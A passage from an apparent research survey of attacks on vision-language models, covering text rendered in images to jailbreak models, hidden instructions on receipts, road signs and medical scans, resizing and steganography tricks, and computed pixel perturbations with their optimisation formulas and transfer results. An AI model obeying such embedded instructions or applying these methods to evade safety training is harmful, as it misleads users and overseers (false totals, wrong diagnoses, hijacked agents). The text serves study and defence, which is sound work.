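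The usual explanation is the gap described earlier, in which image vectors carry roughly the right meaning but fall outside the region that triggers refusals. Gong and colleagues looked for this gap in plots of the models' final layer. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when shown as images. In CogVLM, the groups overlapped in every form. These plots compress thousands of dimensions into two and can distort distances, so I would treat them as an illustration of the explanation and rely more on the table.

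If the explanation is right, the advantage of pictures should shrink once developers train models to refuse harmful images as well. On several newer models it has shrunk or reversed. *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested FigStep on 750 harmful instructions with text and image filters in place. FigStep succeeded 3.2% of the time against GPT-4o, 4.8% against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 33.2% against the open model Qwen2.5-VL. Part of the drop comes from the filters and from a stricter judge, which counted an attack as successful only if the answer received the top harm score.

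*Reading Between the Pixels* compares 1,000 harmful prompts as typed text and as text in images. The typed prompts succeeded more often against GPT-4o (36% vs. 8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (47% vs. 22%), while the two versions succeeded at similar rates against Mistral-Large-3 and the small Qwen3-VL-4B. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models mostly still refuse when an image contains harmful words.

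A picture can do worse than typing because the model must first read it. Roughly,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{read})$$

An attack succeeds only if the model reads the instruction correctly and then complies with it. Models read instructions typed into the prompt correctly nearly every time. FigStep's advantage was that models were more likely to comply when the instruction was in an image. As refusals improve, that advantage disappears, but models still sometimes misread the image. The effect of type size supports this account. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, 6-pixel type almost never worked and medium sizes worked best. Heavy blur, noise and similar damage cut success by 34% to 96%.

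The same work measured the distance between each picture and its text, using two separate embedding models (networks that turn text and images into comparable vectors). Attacks succeeded less often when the distance was larger, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that models with a larger distance between image and word vectors gave more unsafe answers, because they compared whole models, whereas the newer distance varies from picture to picture and mostly tracks how legible the text is.

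### Typed and pictured requests in seven languages

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) tested whether the effect depends on language. They drew three samples of 140 harmful prompts from an existing English collection and machine-translated them into six other languages. They presented each prompt either as typed text or as an image of one line of black text on white, with no typed message. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the success rate for typed text, then for the image.

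| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |
| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |

In Slovenian, all three models complied about 20 percentage points more often when the instructions were rendered as an image than when they were given as text. In English the difference was small, and Llama 4 Scout complied less often with the image, so a test in English alone would have shown little added risk from rendered text.

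Weak refusals in smaller languages cannot explain this alone, because typed Slovenian and Valencian requests mostly failed too. Poor translation is also an unlikely cause, since the typed and image versions used the same translation. Perhaps the difficulties of the language and the image format add up, so that a model reads the Slovenian words in the image well enough to answer them but not well enough to recognise the request as harmful. Alternatively, without a typed message, the model has to infer what the user wants done with the picture, which could change its behaviour even if it reads the text perfectly. Testing the same images with a neutral typed question would have helped to separate these explanations.

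The refusal rate also fell by more than the attack success rate rose. For GPT-4.1 mini in Slovenian, refusals dropped 25 points, from 79% to 54%, while success rose 19 points. Presumably some of the answers that were not refusals were harmless or missed the point. Derner and Batistič also added a standard jailbreak message to the system's instructions. This made the image attack on GPT-4.1 mini less successful in six of the seven languages, perhaps because the message triggers safety behaviour.

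### Text that people overlook

An employee who puts her own request in a photo doesn't mind seeing it there. A restaurant owner who adds an instruction to a receipt has to keep her from noticing it, because she would probably put the receipt aside if she saw a line in bold type telling software to raise the total. He can make the text small or pale, but that can also hide it from the model's image encoder.

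*Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) studies this trade-off in photographs. The method is to find large, even surfaces, such as the side of a bridge, and colour the text to nearly match them. One version gives all the text the average colour of the surface behind it. Another matches each character to the pixels around it, which makes the text almost impossible to see at normal size. The single colour had the highest success rate, but a careful viewer is more likely to notice it. *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Cisco's research on typographic injection found a way around part of the trade-off, using tiny computed changes to the image that bypass safety mechanisms.

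The best-known test of inconspicuous text comes from medicine. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Nature Communications, 2025), Clusmann and colleagues embedded hard-to-notice prompts in medical images and ran 594 attacks on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. According to Pathade's *Invisible Injections* (2025), all four models were susceptible, and the attacks led to harmful output and incorrect diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues later found four models susceptible to both typed and visual injections on eleven surgical decision-support tasks.

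A model counts as "susceptible" whether it fails occasionally or every time, and the oncology models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail. They are better evidence of the kind of harm these attacks can cause. A false report that a scan shows no tumour, like the owner's false total, contains nothing that a model would normally refuse to write.

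### Text that appears after resizing

An attacker can avoid the trade-off if the model receives a different version of the file from the one people see, as in the attack Trail of Bits demonstrated on Google's command-line tool in 2025.

The attack works because software that shrinks a picture computes each new pixel from a few of the old ones. In OpenAI's example, a 6,000 × 6,000 image shrinks from 188 squares per side to 50, or about 27% of its original width. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies one old pixel for each new one and ignores the rest, so about one pixel in fourteen would survive. An attacker who knows which pixels survive can colour them to form an instruction and use the rest to show an ordinary receipt. Smoother methods average several neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to find values that average to the desired colour, which is harder but uses the same principle.

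The attack therefore needs a large reduction in image size. The A4 scan described earlier shrinks only to 86% of its width, so nearly every pixel contributes to the result and few are left for the disguise. The attacker also has to know or guess the resizing method and control the image file. The restaurant owner can't use the attack on a printed receipt, because the employee's camera produces the pixels, but he could if he sent receipts by email. An application that showed users the reduced picture would at least let the employee see the image the model receives.

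### Signs in a physical scene

An attacker who uses a printed sign has no control over the image file. Ling and colleagues assume that the attacker prints an instruction on an ordinary object, such as a paper bag or a poster, and can place it where a camera will see it. They also assume that the attacker knows the system's name but does not know what users will ask and cannot send the system test inputs.

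They chose the wording by generating many candidate instructions, placing each one at random in simulated scenes, and keeping the most legible, as measured by how accurately a separate open model could read it. They chose the position by using another public model to find the parts of a scene that draw the most attention. Legibility seems to matter more than position. In one real-world comparison, the least legible of three instructions never worked, while the worst of three positions still had a 70% success rate, compared with 87% for the best.

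In a small trial, instructions in an image worked more reliably when they addressed the model by name. The researchers told four models that they were called Nova and asked them to count stoplights in a picture. An instruction in the picture to answer "No" instead worked on ChatGPT and Claude but failed on Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese assistant. All four models obeyed the text when it addressed Nova and ignored it when it addressed someone named Bob. Every system in the main experiments was named Nova by default, and the signs used that name. The high success rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows the name, which is realistic for a public product but less so for a company's internal expense assistant.

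In simulated streets and buildings, attack success was above 70% for most of the ten models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, at 16% to 35%. The team then drove a small ground vehicle with a camera through an office, a building and an outdoor road setting, and sent its pictures to six models for navigation decisions. Overall attack success ranged from 80% to 98% and depended heavily on where the camera was.

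| Model | 1 m away | 3 m | 5 m | Seen head-on | At 45° | At 60° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 82% | 36% | 93% | 69% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 89% | 28% | 98% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 1 Pro (002) | 96% | 85% | 31% | 99% | 71% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 50% | 5% | 67% | 53% | 3% |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewing angle. Their figures support this up to about 20 degrees but contradict it at 60. Distance is less of an obstacle than the table suggests, because a vehicle driving towards the sign will eventually get a clear view of it. Darkness had little effect, with success rates of 55% to 97% at night.

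The signs also became unreadable at different points for people and models. In simulation, volunteers gave text rotated by 45 degrees the top score for clarity, but the attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 92% to 43%. Someone checking a room for dangerous signs would therefore overestimate the threat from a tilted one.

The experiment's headline rates are hard to compare with others because all of the models date from 2024 or earlier and an attack counted as successful if the response contained the target word. An attack would therefore count as successful even if the system reported that a sign said "stop" and carried on with its task.

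English signs worked best on every model, the opposite of the language effect that Derner and Batistič found for jailbreaks. GPT-4 Turbo followed 98% of English signs but only 19% to 24% of those in Chinese, French or Spanish, though GPT-4o followed at least 87% in every language. The two results are compatible because less training in a language could weaken both the model's ability to refuse, which helps jailbreaks, and its ability to follow a written instruction in place of its task, which signs depend on. Testing jailbreaks in Slovenian therefore reveals little about how well injections work in that language.

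The strongest defence in these tests was to mask all text in the image before the model processed it. That might suit a robot that never needs to read, but it would hide the receipt text that the expense assistant needs. Masking only suspicious keywords kept the system more useful but let more attacks through, since an instruction such as "stop" or "record a higher total" can be written without suspicious words.

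### Screenshots read by agents

An AI agent that operates a browser or desktop often works from screenshots, so anyone who can add text to a page it visits, for example through a product review or an advertisement, can get that text into a screenshot. Often no person watches each screenshot, so the attacker may not need to hide the text.

*Reading Between the Pixels* gives browser automation and computer-use systems as a reason to study typographic attacks, and it tests type from 6 to 28 pixels, a range that includes the sizes used on most web pages. The attacks had almost no success with the smallest type, which suggests that fine print is a weak route. Resizing makes it weaker still. Under the rule for Claude described earlier, a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot would shrink to about three quarters of its width, so 8-pixel type would arrive at about 6 pixels. An agent that zooms in on part of the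 page would undo this protection.

These results are limited evidence of what an agent would do. The prompts in that test are harmful requests, so success means that the model answered one. The 2026 study of scale-induced shifts, which also concerns web agents, evaluated only the model's descriptions. In a real attack on a shopping agent, the instruction might be to choose a different seller, and the agent could describe the page accurately but still click the wrong button. A test of screenshot injection would need to record the agent's actions.

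### Picture puzzles

NVIDIA's red team demonstrated attacks that use pictures in place of written instructions. In one, a printer, a waving person and a globe stand for "print hello world", and the model writes the corresponding program. In others, a cat beside a document becomes the Unix command `cat`, which displays a file, and a rubbish bin beside a document becomes a command to delete a file. NVIDIA contrasts these with the older method of putting text in the image, in which a line of code printed on a T-shirt leads the model to write the same program.

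The puzzles contain no readable text, so they are not typographic attacks by the definition used here, though they can still be prompt injections. One puzzle is a borderline case because it puts a dot, which is arguably punctuation, between a sleeping person and a stopwatch.

NVIDIA attributes the attack to early fusion, in which a model processes text and image vectors together from its first layers, as in Llama 4. The demonstrations don't establish this, as they include no comparison with other designs. The model's ability to solve puzzles seems at least as important, and NVIDIA notes that developers train current models to solve them. NVIDIA gives no success rates. Solving a puzzle on request is easier than recognising one as an instruction in the middle of another task, so the expense assistant's model might well treat a row of icons on a receipt as decoration.

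### Instructions hidden in the lowest bits

The most extreme claim about invisible instructions concerns steganography, the practice of hiding data inside other data. Each colour value in an ordinary image is a number from 0 to 255, stored as eight bits:

$$v = \sum_{k=0}^{7} b_k \, 2^k$$

Changing the lowest bit, $b_0$, changes the value by 1, which nobody can see. A program can replace the lowest bits of successive values with the bits of a message. A three-letter word takes 24 of these bits, and even a small photo has room for pages of text.

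Published success rates for this method range from 6% to over 90%. The high figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who hid harmful instructions in the lowest bits and succeeded 91.2% of the time on GPT-4o, 95.1% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 65.9% on Qwen2.5-VL, with up to five attempts allowed. The typed prompt helped the attack by asking the model to decode a message from the image. If an attempt failed, another model rewrote the prompt, for example to include the message's length. The hidden text also contained a suffix computed to weaken refusals.

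Pathade tested whether hidden prompts influence a model that is processing the image in the normal way. The basic lowest-bit method succeeded 6.3% of the time. An improved version, which chose its pixels and sometimes changed up to three bits, reached 18.9%, and a combination of three hiding methods averaged 24.3%. Wang and colleagues instead describe a jailbreak by a user who asks the model to do the decoding. The restaurant owner can't write the employee's message, so only Pathade's lower figures are relevant to him.

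There are reasons to doubt even those figures. In Pathade's comparison, plain visible text succeeded only 8.2% of the time, less often than text hidden by the improved method, although models learn to read visible text and have no obvious reason to learn to read hidden text. The paper describes the three parts of the combined method as reinforcing each other, but the combination did worse than the best part alone, which reached 31.8%. In the test of whether people could spot the altered images, the confidence interval for their accuracy, 51.4% to 57.0%, excludes guessing, but the reported p-value of 0.089 does not.

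The images had also changed by more than their lowest bits. A common measure of similarity to the original is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared change in a colour value. Filling every lowest bit with a message changes about half of the values by 1, which gives an MSE of 0.5 and a PSNR of about 51. Pathade's images averaged 38.4, which corresponds to a typical change of about 3. Larger changes of that kind may affect a model, but then they are closer to computed pixel changes than to a message in the lowest bits.

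Ordinary processing should destroy a message hidden only in the lowest bits of an image's pixel values. If a service halves the image's width and height by averaging, every four values become one, so the four original bits can't be recovered. JPEG compression also rounds away small differences. Pathade reports that 67% of attacks survived JPEG compression and 72% survived scaling, but these figures cover all the hiding methods, including one designed to withstand compression.

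A small, uncompressed image could reach the encoder intact, but a patch of 14 × 14 pixels, the size in Gemma 3, has 588 colour values, each carrying one hidden bit. The encoder would have to preserve the exact order of these bits in a vector that it learned to compute for matching images with captions, and captions never depend on such bits. Pathade hypothesises that encoders extract them anyway, but success rates alone can't confirm this.

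There are two possible explanations for why over 90% of the decoding attacks succeeded. The models may have recovered the hidden messages, and Wang and colleagues describe cases in which a model decoded only the first eight bits. Or the models may have guessed a likely harmful request from the visible picture and the typed prompt, especially after several rewrites. Sending the same typed prompts with unaltered copies of the pictures would distinguish the two, because equally harmful answers would show that the hidden bits had contributed nothing.

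## Pixel changes computed to steer the model

In an adversarial perturbation, a white-box attacker calculates a change to a photo's colour values that pushes the model towards an output the attacker has chosen. This attack needs no words, unlike an instruction that a restaurant owner prints on a receipt, which relies on the assistant's ability to read.

### The calculation

Let $x$ be the image, with every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let $q$ be the typed message, and let $y$ be the output the attacker wants. In the form that Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, use, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

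$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta\left(y_t \mid x+\delta,\, q,\, y_{<t}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

$P_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to each token. The wanted output has $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives the wanted output a high probability. $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. The altered values must stay between 0 and 1 for the image to be valid.

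Software can work out the gradient $\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}$, which holds one number per colour value and gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The attack then repeats one update, often thousands of times:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left[\delta^{(k)} - \eta\, \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}\right]$$

$k$ counts the steps and $\eta$ is the step size. Subtracting the gradient moves each value in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then reduces any change larger than $\varepsilon$, in either direction, to $\varepsilon$. Many attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value moves by $\eta$. With $\eta = 1/255$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a value of 200 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 can move between 192 and 208. If a step would take it to 209, the projection returns it to 208.

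A limit of 8/255 is about 3% of a colour value's range. But there are many values to change. LLaVA-1.5, an open model common in this research, takes images of 336 × 336 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 338,688 adjustable numbers. If the model responded to them in a straight line, the best change would lower the loss by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i} |g_i|$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient entry for value $i$. Every small push adds to the others. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out. If all the $g_i$ were equally large, the computed change would have about $\sqrt{338{,}688} \approx 582$ times the effect of typical noise. Real models are not linear, which is why the attack needs many steps, but the sum shows how a faint pattern can do what a grainy camera doesn't.

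The same method works on the samples of a sound recording. It leaves the model itself unchanged, unlike an attack that alters training images.

### Four things to steer towards

| Type | What the calculation makes likely | On a photo of a receipt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong description | Anything except the correct answer | The assistant doesn't recognise a receipt |
| Chosen false description | One particular wrong answer | The assistant takes a snack-bar receipt for a hotel bill |
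| Broken safety rule | Compliance with harmful requests | The assistant answers the employee's typed request for forging advice |
| Hijacked instruction | A sentence or action of the attacker's choice | The assistant sends colleagues' claims to an outsider |

Researchers call an attack untargeted if it aims for any wrong output and targeted if it aims for a specific one. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists jailbreaking, hijacking and hallucination among the possible outcomes of such attacks. The mathematics is nearly the same for each outcome, since the attacker mainly changes the desired output.

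This helps in deciding whether to file a computed pattern under Evade AI Model or prompt injection in ATLAS, since it could go under either. The first two rows are closer to evasion, and the last is a prompt injection without words. AATMF's Visual Adversarial Examples covers all four, so a tester who reports only that entry hasn't said what she tried to make the model do.

### Universal over what

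A perturbation can serve one photo and one question, or it can be universal, a word with several meanings here. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, use it for a single image that draws harmful answers to many different requests. To find one, they add up the loss over many pairs of request $q_n$ and wanted response $y_n$, and if they like over several models $m$ as well:

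$$\mathcal{L}(x') = -\sum_{n}\sum_{m} \log P_m\left(y_n \mid q_n, x'\right)$$

where $x'$ is the attack image. An employee would need to compute such an image only once, and colleagues could attach the same file to their own requests. Other work makes the *change* universal, so that an attacker can add it to any picture. Kim and colleagues attempted both at once in 2024 with what they call doubly universal perturbations. A catalogue entry for universal perturbations should therefore say whether the attack works across requests, across pictures or both. Working across models is a separate property, transfer.

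### Attacking the encoder alone

The calculation above runs through the whole model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, run it only through the vision encoder. They choose a target picture and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{targeted}} = D\left(v(x+\delta),\, v(x_{\text{target}})\right)$$

where $v$ is the encoder's output and $D$ is the mean squared difference between two sets of vectors. If the vectors of a tank come close enough to those of an ambulance, the language model describes an ambulance. For an untargeted attack, they reverse the sign and push the vectors away from the original. They first add a trace of random noise, because the distance between a picture and itself is zero and so is its gradient, which leaves the calculation no direction to start in.

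The method uses only the encoder, which holds 18% of the parameters in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1.6% in FastVLM-7B, so it needs far fewer resources than an attack on the full model. It also suits a gray-box attacker who has access only to the encoder.

An encoder attack gives the attacker less control than an attack on the whole model, which can target a particular sentence. The encoder attack can only make the image imitate another picture, without directly controlling what the language model says about it. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) add that methods of this kind often reduce the scene to one overall vector, which makes it hard to alter a car without altering its background. They also say that these methods ignore the projection between the encoder and the language model.

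### The first image jailbreaks

Before *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), research on adversarial examples had mostly tried to make models output wrong labels. In that paper, Qi, Huang and colleagues used them as universal jailbreaks. They optimised images to make models produce 66 derogatory statements, according to Li, Ren and Zhu, who reuse the material. None of the statements contained instructions, but the images also made models answer requests for instructions, so they seem to have weakened refusal in general.

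In similar work that year, Carlini and colleagues got three open models to produce toxic text, and Bailey and colleagues made images that led models to leak their context or spread disinformation. The term "aligned" can mislead in this early work. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, most of it used a handful of models whose language parts often had no safety training, and toxic text is not always harmful. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that an image can control a model than that it can overcome well-trained refusals.

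### BAP and Agent Smith

BAP (bi-modal adversarial prompt) changes the picture and the typed text together, so in the formula the attacker searches over $q$ as well as $\delta$. The attacker can shift a colour value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but words can't be adjusted in small steps, so the search over text has to work by substitution.

Li, Ren and Zhu tested the published BAP images, which Ying and colleagues had optimised in 2024 with pixel changes limited to 32/255. On the 5,040 queries in MM-SafetyBench, the images succeeded 45.8% of the time against LLaVA-1.5 and 1.7% against Qwen-VL. Li, Ren and Zhu take this as a sign that the images are specific to one model. That may be right, but they describe reusing only the images, not the matching text, so they may have tested only half of the attack. A tester who reports BAP results should record both the image and the text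 used.

*Agent Smith* (2024), by Gu, Zheng and colleagues, is about groups of AI agents that run on multimodal models. According to its subtitle, one image can jailbreak a million of them "exponentially fast". Exponential growth requires the agents to pass the image on. If each agent with the image passes it to one new agent per round, the number of agents with it doubles every round and reaches $2^{20}$, just over a million, after twenty rounds. Real growth would slow as more agents received an image they already had.

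Such an image must make an agent misbehave and also make it pass the image on to other agents. The attack doesn't need to work on other models if all the agents run on the same one, which is a realistic assumption inside one company. A mixture of models might stop the spread. A catalogue should probably record spreading as a separate property, since an instruction written in ordinary text could spread between agents in the same way.

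### Drawing attention away from the safety instructions

The attack in *Seeing No Evil* goes after a particular part of the model's working. A language model decides at each step how much weight, or attention, to give to every earlier token. In LLaVA-1.5 with an ordinary image, the generated tokens give 34% of their attention to the prefix, the standing text that opens the conversation. Li, Ren and Zhu argue that the model keeps retrieving its safe behaviour from there. They therefore add two terms to the loss:

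$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha A_{\text{prefix}} - \beta A_{\text{img}}$$

$A_{\text{prefix}}$ and $A_{\text{img}}$ are the average attention to the prefix and to the image in the last layers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights. Minimising the total shifts attention from the prefix to the image.

With a limit of 32/255, the attack succeeded against Qwen-VL on 94.4% of AdvBench's 520 requests, compared with 68.8% for the 2023 method at the same number of steps. Against LLaVA-1.5, it succeeded on 78% to 84% of requests, depending on the set. Both models are old, and Qwen-VL is several generations behind the current version.

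The smaller comparisons are less reliable, and differences of less than about ten points mean little. On LLaVA-1.5, average success was 59.0% at a limit of 8/255, 72.9% at 16/255, 64.9% at 20/255 and 81.9% at 32/255. A looser limit allows every change that a tighter one does, so a perfect search would do at least as well under it. The drop at 20/255 must therefore come from chance in the search or in the answers. Two tables also give different averages, 80.9% and 72.7%, for what appears to be the same configuration.

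The explanation is also only partly established. Li, Ren and Zhu call the failure "safety blindness" and tested their explanation by forcing attention back to the prefix while the model processed the attack image. The attack's success rate on Qwen-VL fell from 88% to 26% at the strongest setting. At the two weaker settings it was 76% and then 84%, a difference of only four answers out of 50. The strongest setting also shortened the model's output, so some of the fall could come from poorer answers rather than restored safety behaviour. On LLaVA-1.5, the older attack succeeded 56.5% of the time while attention to the prefix apparently rose to 60%, although the same table lists that change as a decrease. If the rise is real, an attack can succeed without drawing attention away from the prefix.

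The images are fragile, which is the most useful result for a defender. The attack's success rate against Qwen-VL dropped from 92% to 6% after mild JPEG compression, and to 10% after shrinking the image by a tenth and enlarging it again. Weak random noise only lowered the rate from 92% to 91%. Phones and upload services often compress or resize photos anyway. But an attacker can account for this processing when computing the pixel changes, so it protects against careless attacks more than careful ones.

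### Wrong descriptions are easy, chosen ones are not

Zini and colleagues tested their encoder attack on 1,000 randomly paired photographs, with 50 steps per image. Each model described the altered image in one sentence. A small language model then judged whether that sentence matched the target image or, for untargeted attacks, no longer matched the original.

| Model | Chosen description, limit 0.05 | Chosen description, limit 0.20 | Wrong description, limit 0.05 |
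| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The limits are fractions of the full pixel range, so 0.05 is nearly 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255, well above the common 8/255. The untargeted rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge would call two descriptions of the same untouched photo different. The gap between the untargeted and targeted rates is still convincing. An untargeted attack succeeds with nearly any change away from the original description, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific description, which random pairing makes very different from the original. An attacker who picks a similar-looking target would do better.

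Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but I doubt their results show this. Its untargeted rate is as high as Qwen's, and quadrupling the limit didn't raise its targeted rate, which suggests that something other than the limit constrained the attack. The method had to be adapted to each encoder, and the adaptation for Phi may have worked less well.

### Whether the images transfer

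The restaurant owner would have to rely on transfer, and the evidence on whether computed images transfer seems to conflict.

Schaeffer and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find images that transfer between models, using more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. Their images always jailbroke the model they were optimised on, usually within 500 steps. The images had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared an encoder or a language model with the original. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

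In the experiments, attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models started from identical weights and one received extra training data, attacking one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. When the only difference was whether the projection had its own earlier training stage, the attack did not transfer. An attack computed against eight near-copies of a model together did work on that model, but an attacker rarely has that many near-copies of a commercial system.

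Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a reason. They consider two networks that give the same output for every input but store information differently inside. Let $w \cdot \phi(x)$ be the output of one, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation and $w$ a set of weights. The other uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation, and the two $Q$s cancel. A change to the input $x$ affects both networks equally. But a change $\delta$ made directly to the internal representation shifts the output by $w \cdot \delta$ in one network and by $w \cdot Q\delta$ in the other. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the second effect is on average only about

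$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

times the size of the first, and half the time it points the wrong way. With 4,096 dimensions, as in LLaVA-1.5, that is 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues claim that text is the native input of a language model with an attached image encoder, so an image acts more like a direct change to the model's internal state. Their tests fit this claim. Text jailbreaks optimised on two models worked on some others up to 100% of the time, while image jailbreaks transferred only when the models' vectors after the projection were closely aligned. Two people worked on both this study and the one it explains, so it isn't independent support.

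Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report a contrasting result in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They used a standard method to maximise the similarity between the altered picture and a target across several public vision encoders from the CLIP family, usually limiting pixel changes to 8/255. They had no access to the commercial models' weights. To test mistaken identity, they altered photos of ten famous people to resemble one another, which gave 90 combinations of original and target.

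| Model | Named the chosen wrong person | Failed to name the right person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people, so the identity test has no results for them. Another test used eight photos of historical events, altered to resemble the phrase "fake news". The altered photos led the six models to call the events fake between 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) of the time. The identity test is better evidence, because visible traces of tampering alone could make a model call a photo fake.

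Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the image has to achieve. Zhang and colleagues try to make the model misidentify what an image shows but otherwise behave normally. Encoders from different developers learn roughly the same task, so a change that makes one confuse two faces may well confuse another. A jailbreak image has to make the language model behave abnormally, and the vectors that do so are probably specific to that model. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction and describe the transfer of image jailbreaks and injections as unreliable.

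In one of the team's own cases, a wrong description led to a broken rule. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request to depict one of ten public figures smoking a cigar by a pool. After the team altered the photos to resemble invented faces, it accepted 86% of the requests, and most of the results in a sample showed the real person perfectly. The model's decision was apparently based on the false identity, while the part that draws the picture used what was visible. A test that records only outcomes would count this as a jailbreak that transferred.

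### Claims that jailbreaks transfer too

Some groups do report that jailbreaks transfer between models. Niu and colleagues claimed success on several open models in 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Niu's group counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could pass, and gave no success rate for the models without the attack. When Schaeffer's group sent one of the published example requests to the same model with no image, they got a nearly identical answer. They count an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful, useful to the attacker and worse than what an ordinary image would produce.

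*Seeing No Evil* gives two sets of figures for images built on Qwen-VL.

| Target | In the main text | Average in the appendix | 2023 method, appendix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.6% | 29.6% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8% | 34.8% | 11.6% |

The appendix is more credible, since its averages match its results for the four sets of requests it lists. GPT-4o's highest result on any set is 18.6%, so 52.0% can't be an average of those results. Without a rate for unaltered images, even the lower figures don't show how much the perturbation contributed. The target models also date from 2024.

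In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) say earlier attack images failed to transfer because the search fitted them too closely to one model. Their attack, UltraBreak, restricts the image's patterns by transforming and smoothing it during the search, and targets the meaning of a harmful answer instead of its exact words. They report strong transfer across models and requests.

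Fitting to a single model can't fully explain the failure to transfer, because optimizing against groups of eight didn't help Schaeffer and colleagues. They suspected a related cause, which is that images give the search too much freedom. A text attack with 20 tokens has roughly $10^{100}$ possible forms, while their 512 × 512 images had about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$, so a search can find an image that works on eight models through details that have no effect on a ninth. UltraBreak's restrictions are the kind of remedy they proposed. The negative result therefore probably applies to one family of methods, and a catalogue that treats image jailbreaks as tied to a single model would be out of date if UltraBreak's results hold up.

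A false description is more promising for the restaurant owner, but a receipt is a poor image to try it on because models read printed words well. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the limit on pixel changes to 32/255 to disguise packages of medicine. When they altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot also failed if the user asked what the text said, as the user of an expense assistant always does. A seller's product photo suits the attack much better. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, recommended a toy watch made of sweets after the team altered the toy's picture to resemble an Apple Watch.

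### Whether the change has to be invisible

Many definitions call these changes imperceptible. The limit $\varepsilon$ is meant to guarantee that, but it restricts how much each colour value can change and doesn't measure what people notice. Zini and colleagues call an image at nearly 13/255 indistinguishable from the original. Li, Ren and Zhu make the same judgement at 16/255, but they cite similarity scores and don't mention viewers. Zhang and colleagues concede that even at 4/255 or 8/255, their changes tend to leave features an attentive person could see in a large picture. However, attacks are starting to work with smaller changes. The full title of *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) refers to targeted substitution at 4/255 or below, which is under 2% of the range.

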